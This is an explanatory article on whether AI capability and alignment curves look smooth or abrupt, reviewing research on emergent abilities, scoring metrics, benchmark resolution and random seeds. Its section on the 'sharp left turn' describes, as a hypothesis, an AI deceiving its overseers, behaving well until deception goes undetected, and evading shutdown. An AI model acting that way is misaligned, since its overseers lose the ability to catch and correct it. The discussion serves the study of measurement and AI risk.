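# Metric choice and whether AI capability and alignment curves look smooth or abrupt

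## What a capability or alignment curve shows, and why its shape is disputed

A capability curve is a graph of how well artificial intelligence systems do some task as the systems change. The vertical axis shows a score, such as the percentage of arithmetic problems a model gets right. The horizontal axis usually shows the size of the model, the number of training steps one model has completed, or each system's release date. An alignment curve has the same form, but its score measures whether a system behaves as its developers and users intend, for example by tracking how often it lies to them or gives help it should refuse.

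People draw these curves largely to guess what future systems will do, and for that purpose the shape matters more than the height. A developer can extend a steadily rising curve to prepare for what comes next, but can't foresee a sudden jump from the flat scores of the models before it. The shape, however, depends partly on the models and partly on choices about what to count as success, what to average, and how many models to test.

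The horizontal axis also involves choices. Researchers use *scale* to mean a model's size (its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network), the amount of its training data, or the computation used to train it. Release date is a less precise measure because it combines the effects of size with those of better data and training methods.

### Metrics, latent scores and seeds

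A *metric* is a rule that turns a model's outputs into a number, such as the share of sums it gets exactly right. A *thresholded metric* counts each output only as pass or fail. If the problem is 748 + 165 = 913, an answer of 912 scores zero, just as a word would. A *continuous metric* changes slightly when the model's probabilities change slightly. One example is the probability a language model assigns to the correct answer, which a tester can record even when the model rates another answer as more probable.

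Suppose a test grades the answer a model rates most likely. A model that gives the right sum a probability of 0.30 and some wrong sum 0.40 fails. A slightly larger model that gives the right sum 0.38 and the wrong one 0.36 passes. On that problem, the thresholded metric has risen from 0 to 1, and the continuous metric from 0.30 to 0.38.

Many pass-or-fail verdicts are based on a *latent score*, a graded quantity that the published chart may leave out. For example, a list of school exam passes and fails does not distinguish a candidate who failed with 49 marks out of 100 from one who failed with 3.

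An *aggregate score* is one number averaged over many prompts, tasks or categories. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, averages 57 tests in subjects including mathematics, history and law. A model that gets half the answers right in every subject has the same average as one that gets every answer right on half the material and none on the rest.

A *random seed* is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters. Two runs that differ only in seed can produce models with different abilities. For example, only one of them might be able to add three-digit numbers. Because large training runs are expensive, a point on a capability curve normally represents a single run, and how a second run would have scored is unknown.

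### Three-digit addition and the definition of emergence

The best-known sudden rise is in GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3 as a family of eight language models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The test gave each model some worked examples, then asked it to add two random whole numbers below 1,000. Only the exact answer counted as correct, and each model was scored on 2,000 problems. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%.

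Memorisation does not explain the last figure. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 test problems and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was attempting the calculation.

The rise looks abrupt on an ordinary graph because nearly all of it falls between the last two models. But the family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap, so the data cannot show whether accuracy jumped suddenly or climbed steeply within it. The shape also depends on the vertical axis. On a logarithmic axis, which shows ratios, the steeper stretch comes earlier, where the ordinary graph is almost flat. Accuracy rose at least eightfold between the 2.7-billion model (the largest below 6 billion) and the 13-billion one, a fivefold growth in size, then tenfold over the next thirteenfold growth. On a different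 task, unscrambling words, the same models mostly improved smoothly with size.

Ganguli and colleagues were struck by the contrast between sudden jumps on single tasks and the models' overall performance. A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text, and loss falls so regularly with scale that researchers fit simple formulas, called scaling laws, to it. But a single task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while overall loss changes slowly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are far easier to forecast than the weather on a particular day. This explains well why smooth loss and a sudden jump can coexist, but it doesn't predict when a particular jump will come, which they wrote was not clear to them either.

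Wei, Tay and colleagues gave the phenomenon its usual name and definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph, performance stays near random guessing until the models reach some critical scale, then rises well above it. They called this a *phase transition*, borrowing the term from physics to mean a qualitative change in behaviour over a narrow range.

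Calling an ability emergent combines two separate claims. One is sharpness, meaning that the score rises a great deal over a small range of scale. The other is unpredictability, meaning that the earlier data gave no basis for expecting the rise. A change can be sharp but predictable, as when water on a steady flame suddenly starts to boil at a known temperature. A score can also rise gradually from chance over a hundredfold growth in scale, starting at a point no one foresaw. Wei and colleagues infer unpredictability from an ability's absence in small models, but this inference holds only if the flat score was the only thing available to extrapolate. It would fail if a second measurement of the same small models was already rising.

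Their best evidence for unpredictability comes from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it in the setting they examined, even at 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that redesign, which suggests they had misinterpreted GPT-3's flat curve.

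The scale at which an ability appears can differ between model families. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests by many contributors, on which GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA at 137 billion performed near chance, while PaLM did better with 62 billion. Better training data may explain the difference. A curve that plots performance against parameter count across model families therefore mixes the effect of size with the effects of everything else that differs between them.

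Wei and colleagues also raised an objection that later critics developed into the argument that emergence is largely an artefact of scoring. They noted that giving credit only for exact matches may make small, accumulating gains look like a jump. They checked six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose headline scores had not moved. They did not think this settled the matter, because it did not let them predict where the headline score would jump, and jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

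In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that much of the dispute has focused on the wrong evidence. They follow the complexity researchers Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who hold that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can show that an ability is emergent without evidence of a new mechanism inside the network. That is a reasonable standard for a theory of emergence, but a developer deciding whether to release the next model needs to know whether it will behave differently from the last one, and the curves are still most of the available evidence for that.

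### The sharp left turn

The "sharp left turn" is a hypothesis about sudden change in alignment, which Nate Soares put forward in his June 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*. Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. He expects that at some point a system's capabilities will begin to generalise far beyond its training, well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its alignment will not generalise with them. In his view, good behaviour that looked solid in training will turn out to have been shallow.

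Soares's analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for reproductive success and gave them a taste for food and sex as a means to it. Once humans could reason well enough to pursue reproduction deliberately, they invented condoms instead. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate and effective thinking, so capabilities converge, but nothing comparable pushes a system's goals towards the ones its makers intended. A capable system also has reasons to get round its restrictions, because almost any goal is easier to reach if no one shuts the system down.

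Soares expects capabilities to leap too, but alignment could still fail abruptly if capabilities improve gradually. Suppose a model gets a few per cent better at deceiving its overseers with each version, while they get no better at spotting deception. They would catch every lie for many versions, then begin to miss some. The model's skill would not have jumped, but its opportunities to deceive them undetected would have, and a model with aims of its own would have had reason to behave well until then. *Continuity assumptions*, a forum essay on the premises behind such forecasts, similarly distinguishes systems that may be misaligned but are not competent at hiding it from systems whose deception their overseers cannot notice. In what the essay calls a "Discrete World", alignment techniques that work on one side of such a boundary usually do not carry over to the other.

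The hypothesis is hard to test with curves because Soares predicts that systems will score better and better on alignment metrics before the turn, creating a false sense of security. Good results are therefore weak evidence to him. He concedes that this is inconvenient, since people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. He says some things could change his mind, such as a better technical understanding of intelligence, or systems passing certain (unspecified) capability thresholds without incident. People disagree about what smooth progress so far implies for the hypothesis.

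Curves could mislead about a failure of this kind in two opposite ways. A sudden-looking alignment failure could hide a smooth trend, in which case someone who had tracked the latent score might have seen the failure coming, and the testers would be partly responsible for the surprise. A smooth score could also hide a sharp change in rare dangerous behaviour, so a reassuring chart would not rule out the event that Soares describes.

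### Why alignment is harder to score than arithmetic

Anyone can check an arithmetic answer such as 748 + 165 = 913. Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, points out that proof-verification software gives formal mathematics an outside source of perfect judgement, and that moral philosophy, law and the question of how to build AI that leads to a good future have no such source. He quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that reality "hits back" when a system holds a wrong belief, but not when its goals match the training signal on the cases tested and diverge elsewhere. Both are writing about how systems learn, but the lack of an outside check affects measurement just as much, because a tester who wants to grade honesty or good intentions has no answer key.

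So a judge has to do it, either a person or another AI model. Judges often give graded ratings, and whoever runs the test then chooses a pass mark, which applies a threshold to a latent score. Judges also make mistakes, and when the behaviour is uncommon, these mistakes can outnumber the real cases. For example, a judge might catch every harmful response but also wrongly flag one harmless response in a hundred. If the true rate of harm is 0.1%, the measured rate is about 1.1%. If the true rate then rises tenfold, to 1%, the measured rate rises to about 2%, which is less than double.

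Even a test with right answers can give contradictory curves. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, chosen partly because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong. According to Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 models became more likely to repeat human falsehoods as they grew, whereas on a multiple-choice version DeepMind's Gopher stayed near chance until its largest model, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20% above chance. The two results differ in both model family and question format, so it would be rash to conclude from either one that scale makes models more or less truthful.

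Testers also can't cover everything that people might ask a chatbot, whereas they could try all million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 1,000. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on GPT-3. Its developers had adapted the model for one purpose, but players found ways to make it discuss any subject they liked, so the developers had in effect given them access to everything it could do.

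The failures that matter most are also rare. Hardly anyone will care if a model gets one in 100,000 sums wrong, but helping to plan a mass poisoning once in 100,000 requests is a serious failure, and an average score would hide it. A test of 2,000 prompts, the number Brown and colleagues used for addition, would have about a 2% chance of catching even one such response. A service that handled a million requests of that kind a day would produce about ten such responses daily.

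## How scoring rules turn gradual improvement into a sudden jump

Wei and colleagues suspected that exact-match scoring makes small gains look like a jump, but they couldn't say how much of the suddenness it explained. A year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned this suspicion into a formula and tested it in three ways. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, such as words, parts of words or digits, and a model's per-token error rate is its chance of getting any one token wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this rate falls smoothly as models grow, and that jumps appear when researchers score the same outputs with a metric that distorts it.

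### The formula for exact match

The argument starts from the scaling laws. Suppose that a model's loss per token falls as a power law in its number of parameters, N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^a, where c is positive and a is negative

The constant c fixes the units, since a model with c parameters has a loss of 1. The exponent a sets how fast the loss falls as models get larger. If a is -0.5, a model a hundred times larger has a tenth of the loss.

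The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Reversing the logarithm gives p, the probability of producing one correct token:

p(N) = exp(-(N/c)^a)

Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the tokens are equally hard and the errors on them are independent, the probabilities multiply:

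exact match(N) ≈ p(N)^L

For a five-token answer, a per-token probability of 0.5 gives an exact-match score of 3%, while 0.9 gives 59% and 0.99 gives 95%. A model can therefore get half of all tokens right and still fail almost every question. Raising the per-token probability by one percentage point adds about 0.3 points to the exact-match score when the probability is near 0.5, but almost 5 points when it is near 0.99.

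The table follows an invented family of models through these steps, with a set at -0.5 and answers five tokens long.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Probability of a correct token | Exact match | Average wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 3.16 | 4% | under 0.001% | 4.8 |
| c | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10c | 0.32 | 73% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 100c | 0.10 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 1,000c | 0.03 | 97% | 85% | 0.2 |

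Someone who had tested only the two smallest models would see exact match stuck below 1%, even though the per-token probability had risen ninefold.

The formula also weakens the case a little. Multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as dividing N by L^(1/|a|), so any model's exact-match score equals the per-token probability of a smaller model in the family. Here the factor is 5 squared, or 25. The model with 100c parameters gets 61% of answers exactly right, and a model with 4c parameters would get 61% of tokens right. With model size on a logarithmic axis, the exact-match curve is the per-token curve moved to the right, and it is no steeper. Requiring a longer answer delays the rise, which leaves the small models on the flat part of the curve. That helps explain why nobody foresaw the rise, but it explains less about why the rise is sharp once it begins.

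The formula rests on rough assumptions, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit. One is that errors within an answer are independent, which they aren't. But the formula can hold without independence. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, define q as the chance of getting a step right given that all the earlier steps were right. The chance of completing r steps is then exactly q^r, whether or not errors tend to cluster, as long as q is the same at each step.

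A more serious assumption is that the per-token error on the task falls as smoothly as the loss on text in general. Ganguli and colleagues had pointed out that smooth overall loss doesn't guarantee smooth progress on a single task. If the probability of getting a single digit right jumped at some model size, exact match would jump too, and the metric would not be the cause. The formula shows that a smooth improvement can produce a late, steep curve, but experiments are needed to show whether the improvement on a given task is smooth.

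### Two metrics that give partial credit

If exact match creates the jump, rescoring the same outputs with a more forgiving metric should remove it. For answers written out in full, Schaeffer and colleagues used *token edit distance*, the number of token additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If we ignore additions and deletions, the average distance is L × (1 - p). For a five-token answer, that is 2.5 wrong tokens at p = 0.5, 0.5 at p = 0.9 and 0.05 at p = 0.99. Equal gains in p reduce the average distance by equal amounts, however weak the model is.

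Wei and colleagues also saw jumps on multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the usual metric for these questions, *multiple-choice grade*, has its own threshold. It gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

Their continuous alternative was the *Brier score*, which meteorologists devised to judge probability forecasts. For a question with two possible answers, it is (1 - p)², where p is the probability given to the correct answer, and lower is better. If four models of increasing size give the correct answer probabilities of 0.40, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60, their multiple-choice grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and their Brier scores are 0.36, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.16.

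This example has only one question, but a real test has hundreds. If larger models pass the halfway mark on different questions at different sizes, the small steps average out to a smooth curve. A sudden jump appears only if the models pass the mark on most questions at about the same size. In the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) defines a pass-or-fail score as the probability that a latent score Z exceeds a threshold, so the spread of Z determines how sharply the pass rate changes. Suppose that, as models grow, the average latent score rises from one point below the pass mark to one point above it. If scores on individual questions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the pass rate rises from practically 0% to practically 100%. If the standard deviation is 2 points, it rises only from 31% to 69%.

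### Too few test questions

Schaeffer and colleagues gave a second, lesser cause, which they called resolution. Scores on a test with n questions can only be multiples of 1/n. A model with a true accuracy of 0.3% can't score 0.3% on a 100-question test and will most likely score zero.

Exact match makes this worse because it turns moderate per-token probabilities into tiny scores. Consider three models that get each token right with probability 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. On five-token answers, their true exact-match scores are 0.03%, 0.24% and 1.0%. If each takes a 100-question test, the chance of scoring zero is 97% for the first, 78% for the second and 36% for the third. The third model is twice as likely as the first to get each token right, yet the published chart might well show zero for all three. A tester would need more than 3,000 questions to expect one correct answer from the first model.

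The rule that a true score below 1/n is measured as zero is only approximate. A model whose true score is 1/n still has a 37% chance of getting nothing right, and one slightly below that level may get an answer right by luck and look better than it is. Scoring individual tokens avoids much of this problem, because 100 five-token answers contain 500 tokens to check.

The third factor on their list is a shortage of large models. The gap between GPT-3's two largest models, discussed earlier, is an example.

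### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3, the model family in which researchers had first reported emergence. At the time, OpenAI offered outside users four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two worked examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. The researchers drew three predictions from the formula. Edit distance should improve smoothly where exact match jumps. A test with more questions should show that small models score above zero on exact match. As answers get longer, exact match should shrink geometrically, while edit distance should grow roughly in proportion to answer length.

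All three results matched their predictions. Under exact match, the family showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size. They then generated more test questions, though they don't say how many, and found that every model scored above chance on both tasks. Exact-match accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula requires.

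Berti and colleagues make several objections in their survey, and the one about the axis is sound. For the experiment with more questions, Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much height as a rise from 10% to 100%. For answers of three to five digits, accuracy still went from below 10% in the smaller models to nearly 100% in the largest. That is a large change on any axis, so the caption's statement that the emergent abilities "evaporate" with better statistics is too strong. The logarithmic axis was still a reasonable way to show that the small models scored above zero, because 0.1% and 0% look identical on an ordinary axis. The experiment therefore rebuts the claim that small models lacked the ability, but the sharp rise in accuracy remains.

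Another objection is that edit distance can misrepresent how far off an answer is. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. An answer of 2724 is off by 7,000, but Berti and colleagues point out that its edit distance is only 1, the same as for 9723. Conversely, if the correct answer is 10000, an answer of 9999 is off by only 1, but its edit distance is 5 because the two numbers share no digits.

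This is a good reason not to treat edit distance as a measure of arithmetic skill, but it is a weaker objection to the argument about scoring, which depends only on a graded record of how the outputs change. However, a model could reduce its edit distance by learning that sums of four-digit numbers usually have four or five digits, or by getting the last digit right, which requires no carrying. Neither shows that it is close to adding correctly. A smooth substitute is useful for forecasting only if progress on it leads to progress on the thing people care about, and Schaeffer and colleagues' tests don't establish that for edit distance.

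Berti and colleagues also object that some of the edit-distance curves are uneven, and that the claim of agreement with the formula rests on visual resemblance, without error bounds or a statistical test. Both objections are correct. The data also cover only four models, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next, so no metric can show what happened between those two sizes. This limitation applies equally to claims of a jump in the exact-match scores.

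### Counting jumps in BIG-Bench

Outsiders couldn't query most of the other model families with reported emergent abilities, so Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published results from BIG-Bench. They treated each combination of a task, a metric and a model family as a separate case. They reasoned that if an ability really appears suddenly, the jump should show up under every reasonable metric, whereas jumps produced by scoring should cluster under a few metrics.

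To find jumps they used an *emergence score*. Let y1, y2, y3 and so on be a family's results on one task, in order of model size. Then:

emergence score = s × (highest y - lowest y) ÷ √(median of (y2 - y1)², (y3 - y2)², …)

The sign s is +1 if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst result, and -1 if it comes from a smaller one. The rest of the formula compares the full range of results with the typical step from one model to the next. BIG-Bench's contributors invented this measure and called it breakthroughness. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) explains that they paired it with a measure called linearity, which uses the mean instead of the median, so one very large step lowers the score rather than leaving it unchanged.

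Schaeffer and colleagues found that at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. In a list that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 definition of emergence, had compiled by hand, 4 of the 39 metrics showed it. Two of those, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Schaeffer and colleagues also took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models jumped under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score.

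According to Berti and colleagues, the analysis counted a case as emergent only if its score exceeded 100, meaning that the full range was more than 100 times the median step. They consider this too strict and suggest that scores between 20 and 100 could also qualify. The 2023 preprint states no cut-off in its text, but its count of 5 must depend on one. Berti and colleagues give the example of a family of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median step is 10, the range is 85, and the emergence score is 8.5. Most people would call the last step a jump. Perfectly even progress from 5% to 90% over four models would have scored 3.

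The example's score of 8.5 is well below the minimum of 20 that Berti and colleagues suggest, which makes the example more awkward than they intend. The problem is that the formula is sensitive to how many weak models a family contains. Adding four smaller models that score 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% leaves the final jump from 20% to 90% unchanged, but it reduces the typical step to 1 point and raises the emergence score to 89, so no single cut-off can be fair to families with different numbers of small models.

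The objection to the cut-off therefore holds, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the cut-off. Wei chose his cases by hand, without a cut-off, and he wasn't trying to show that emergence was an artefact, yet the jumps on his list are concentrated under two metrics.

An objection that is harder to dismiss is that the 92% figure means little without knowing how often BIG-Bench used those two metrics. If most tasks report one or the other, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause, and Schaeffer and colleagues give no such baseline. The 39 metrics also don't all score the same kind of work. Five have gender bias or gender stereotypes in their names, and there is no reason to expect a sudden jump on those. Schaeffer and colleagues do point out that BIG-Bench often scores a task with several metrics, so a jump under one and none under another is informative. Comparing metrics on the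 same task is what matters, and the LaMDA rescoring does this directly.

The LaMDA evidence is limited, however. Berti and colleagues count three tasks on which changing the metric removed the jump, and note that another task, on Swahili proverbs, showed no emergence even under the original metric. Three tasks in one model family are enough to show that the effect happens, but not how common it is, and other researchers have since reported jumps that remain under the Brier score.

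Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some reported jumps may be flukes. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, someone who looks through every combination will find a few odd curves by chance. They put the total at around a million combinations, but their own figures multiply to 88,000, and most tasks don't use all 40 metrics. Still, even a few thousand curves would include some that jump at the end by chance.

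### Making jumps on purpose

In the remaining test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce a jump in models where nobody had reported one, which should be possible if metrics can create emergence. They used three kinds of network on image recognition and image reconstruction.

The first was a set of small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it. As the networks grew, the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt images fell smoothly. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of images a network rebuilt with an error below a fixed cut-off. For some cut-offs, such as 0.003 or 0.004, that share stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

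The other two experiments imitated the all-or-nothing marking of multi-digit sums. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, learned to classify handwritten characters from many alphabets, and a small convolutional network learned to classify handwritten digits. In both cases, accuracy on single images rose gradually with network size. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit only if a network classified several images in a row correctly, the curve stayed flat and then rose steeply. The arithmetic is the same as for tokens. For groups of ten images, 80% accuracy per image becomes 11% per group, and 95% becomes 60%.

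These experiments show that the choice of metric can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump. They were well controlled, because the researchers knew that the underlying improvement was smooth. But the researchers searched for cut-offs and group sizes that would produce a jump, so the experiments don't show that any particular jump in a language model arose this way.

The single-image results show that a thresholded metric can rise smoothly, a point missing from the paper. On each image, the network either names the digit or fails, but overall accuracy still rose smoothly because the networks learned easy images before hard ones and the steps averaged out. The jump came from requiring several successes at once. According to an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), vision researchers had seen no emergence because they didn't use the harsh metrics of language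 research. That is right about exact match on long answers, but less convincing about multiple-choice grade, which judges one answer at a time, as image classification does.

### What later researchers made of it

Schaeffer and colleagues softened their claim within the year. In the May 2023 preprint, they wrote that the choice of metric is "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version presented at NeurIPS that December, they wrote that it is "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". They also allowed that some abilities may really appear abruptly, for example if the power law that governs the loss changes its slope at some model size, while others owe their jump to the metric. People who cite the paper as proof that emergence is an illusion are often citing the earlier claim.

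The Stanford HAI article drew a bolder conclusion under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", but the three tests don't support it. They all rescore models whose results the researchers already had. None of them fits a smooth curve to the smaller models and checks whether it predicts the score of a held-out largest model. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* still emphasizes that extrapolating the curves of smaller models doesn't easily predict emergence. A continuous metric answers that point only if it can be used to forecast the scores of larger models.

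There may also be a good reason to use a harsh metric. If a payment system gets one digit of an account number wrong, the money goes to the wrong person, even though the edit distance is low. Exact match is the right metric for such work, and a rise from 3% to 95% is a real change in the model's usefulness, even if accuracy on each digit improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and add that they know of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind.

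All the language models in the 2023 paper's experiments are several generations old, and recent authors now mostly treat the paper as an argument about measurement rather than a verdict on emergence. Berti and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to 2026, find its conclusion less robust than it seems and say the GPT-3 jumps did not go away. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) contrasts it with an experiment in which a tipping point remained under continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) calls the critique foundational and follows its advice to use continuous measurements, but reports jumps in several of them. Zhao and Ren claim only that nonlinear scoring "can produce" apparent thresholds. Some recent work still presents the 2023 case without the objections to it, including *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which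 calls the suddenness "contested".

The precautions Zhao recommends taking before claiming that an ability is emergent are the part that has lasted. They are to replace exact match with a continuous score where possible, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove the worked examples, and look inside the network for a measure of progress that changes before the visible jump. Some claims pass all of these checks and are stronger for it.

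## Jumps that remain when the scoring is continuous

Scoring rules don't produce every jump. Since 2023, several groups have switched to continuous metrics and still found abrupt changes, and one has traced them to particular events inside the network.

### A turning point in the training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, changed the horizontal axis as well as the metric. They trained three language models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each model (a *checkpoint*) about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. They plotted the scores against *pre-training loss*, the loss on the general text that a model learns from in the first stage of training. They found that models with the same loss got about the same scores, even when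 one was a small model after long training and the other a large model after short training.

Du and colleagues found that scores on eight of twelve benchmarks rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, models of all three sizes scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. They also rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Models began to beat chance on both metrics at the same loss as on accuracy.

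The Brier score was already falling before that point, but it can fall without the model getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The score adds up the squared error on each option, so with four options, a model that gives each one 25% scores 0.75. Suppose a weak model always gives option A 70% and the others 10% each. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four options, its average score is 1.02. As the model loses its preference for A, its score falls to 0.75. Du and colleagues make the same point about their own models, whose early Brier scores improved but were no better than guessing.

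They found a bend in the curve rather than a leap in ability, since scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2. The bend still contradicts the idea that a continuous metric will always reveal steady progress among the weaker models. They rescored only the two multiple-choice exams and gave no continuous score for GSM8K, which counts an answer only if it matches exactly and is therefore closer to the arithmetic tests on which partial credit made so much difference. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their own models, because a different body of text, or a different way of splitting it into tokens, changes the loss.

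Du and colleagues don't know what happens at 2.2. They suggest that the four late tests are harder. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a format much like MMLU's, improved from the start.

### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Du and colleagues trained each of their three main models once. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, from a team at Harvard University, instead trained the same small transformers hundreds of times. In the main task, the models trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and wrote each answer backwards, starting from the units. The test used 40-digit numbers, so a model could do well only if it had learned a method that worked beyond the lengths in its training data. At each model size, the team trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed.

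At many model sizes the scores fell into two clusters, with some runs adding well and others failing almost completely. The team counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the sums right. As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common score switched suddenly from the low cluster to the high one.

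A smooth rise in the chance of success can produce a jump on a published chart. For example, suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed run 2%, and that the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score over many runs | Scores from one run at each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| Second | 20% | 20% | 2% |
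| Third | 50% | 46% | 90% |
| Fourth | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| Largest | 95% | 86% | 90% |

Someone who trained one model at each size would see a single clean jump about 72% of the time, with the jump equally likely to come after the second size or the third. About 27% of the time, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded, and the curve would zigzag.

The Harvard team found this variety on a second task, counting from one number to another, when they drew a separate curve across model sizes for each of 250 seeds. With the same data and settings, seed 93 gave an abrupt jump and seed 205 an almost straight line. Reusing a seed number at a new size doesn't continue the earlier run, because the starting values of the two networks have no meaningful relation. A conventional scaling curve therefore joins separate draws from a distribution that changes with model size.

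The distribution itself also changed suddenly, but at a small model size. Among the addition models, successful runs first appeared when the network reached three layers, or two *attention heads* per layer (the components with which a transformer draws on earlier tokens). Their scores formed a separate high cluster instead of rising gradually from those of the failed runs. On the counting task, one-layer models of every width tested counted almost perfectly within their training length, but none could count beyond it. The ability therefore required a minimum size, but most runs acquired it only at sizes well above that minimum, so someone who saw one run per size would probably overestimate it.

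Exact match could have created the two clusters, since it turns moderate differences between runs into extreme ones. To check, the team took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged these values over the answers. They used the highest loss because a few wrong digits barely change the average loss over a long number. This measure changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, but the addition runs still fell into two clusters. The failed counting runs were more spread out, and the split was less clear.

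### The same split in larger models

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so the Harvard team approximated it with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the 80 versions of the smaller model scored close to 0%. With 10%, some scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher.

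The loss on MMLU answers split too. At the 10% mixture, a test for multiple peaks rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). Loss also separated the weakest models into clusters that accuracy had merged, because those models all scored about zero. But the loss on ordinary training text formed one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so the split isn't just a general difference between good and bad runs.

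This is weaker evidence about large models than the addition experiment is about small ones. A score of 0% on a four-option test is worse than guessing, so the model wasn't answering in the required format. The split is mostly between versions that relearned the format and versions that didn't, and all of them started from the same pre-trained network. The team reported that the 1.5-billion-parameter model did consistently well at 10%, where the smaller one split, but they trained it for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so size alone may not account for the difference. The main text gives 80 runs per mixture for both models, while an appendix gives 20 for the larger.

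A grammar experiment is cleaner, because the researchers knew which two rules the models could learn. They trained transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. English moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, but all the questions in the training data also fitted a simpler rule, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The test used sentences on which the two rules give different answers. Three-layer models scored around 70%, without splitting into two groups, because they applied neither rule consistently. Of the 80 six-layer models, most scored 100% by applying the English rule, and a few scored 0% by applying the simpler one. The larger models were more systematic, but they did not all learn the same rule.

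### Learning where to look

Neither seed experiment shows how successful runs differ from failed ones. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the difference inside Pythia, a public family of language models with checkpoints from throughout training. They used models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. They tested each ability with one prompt, checking whether the model's most probable next token was correct. In the repetition test, the prompt was a series of numbers followed by the same series without its last number, which the model had to supply.

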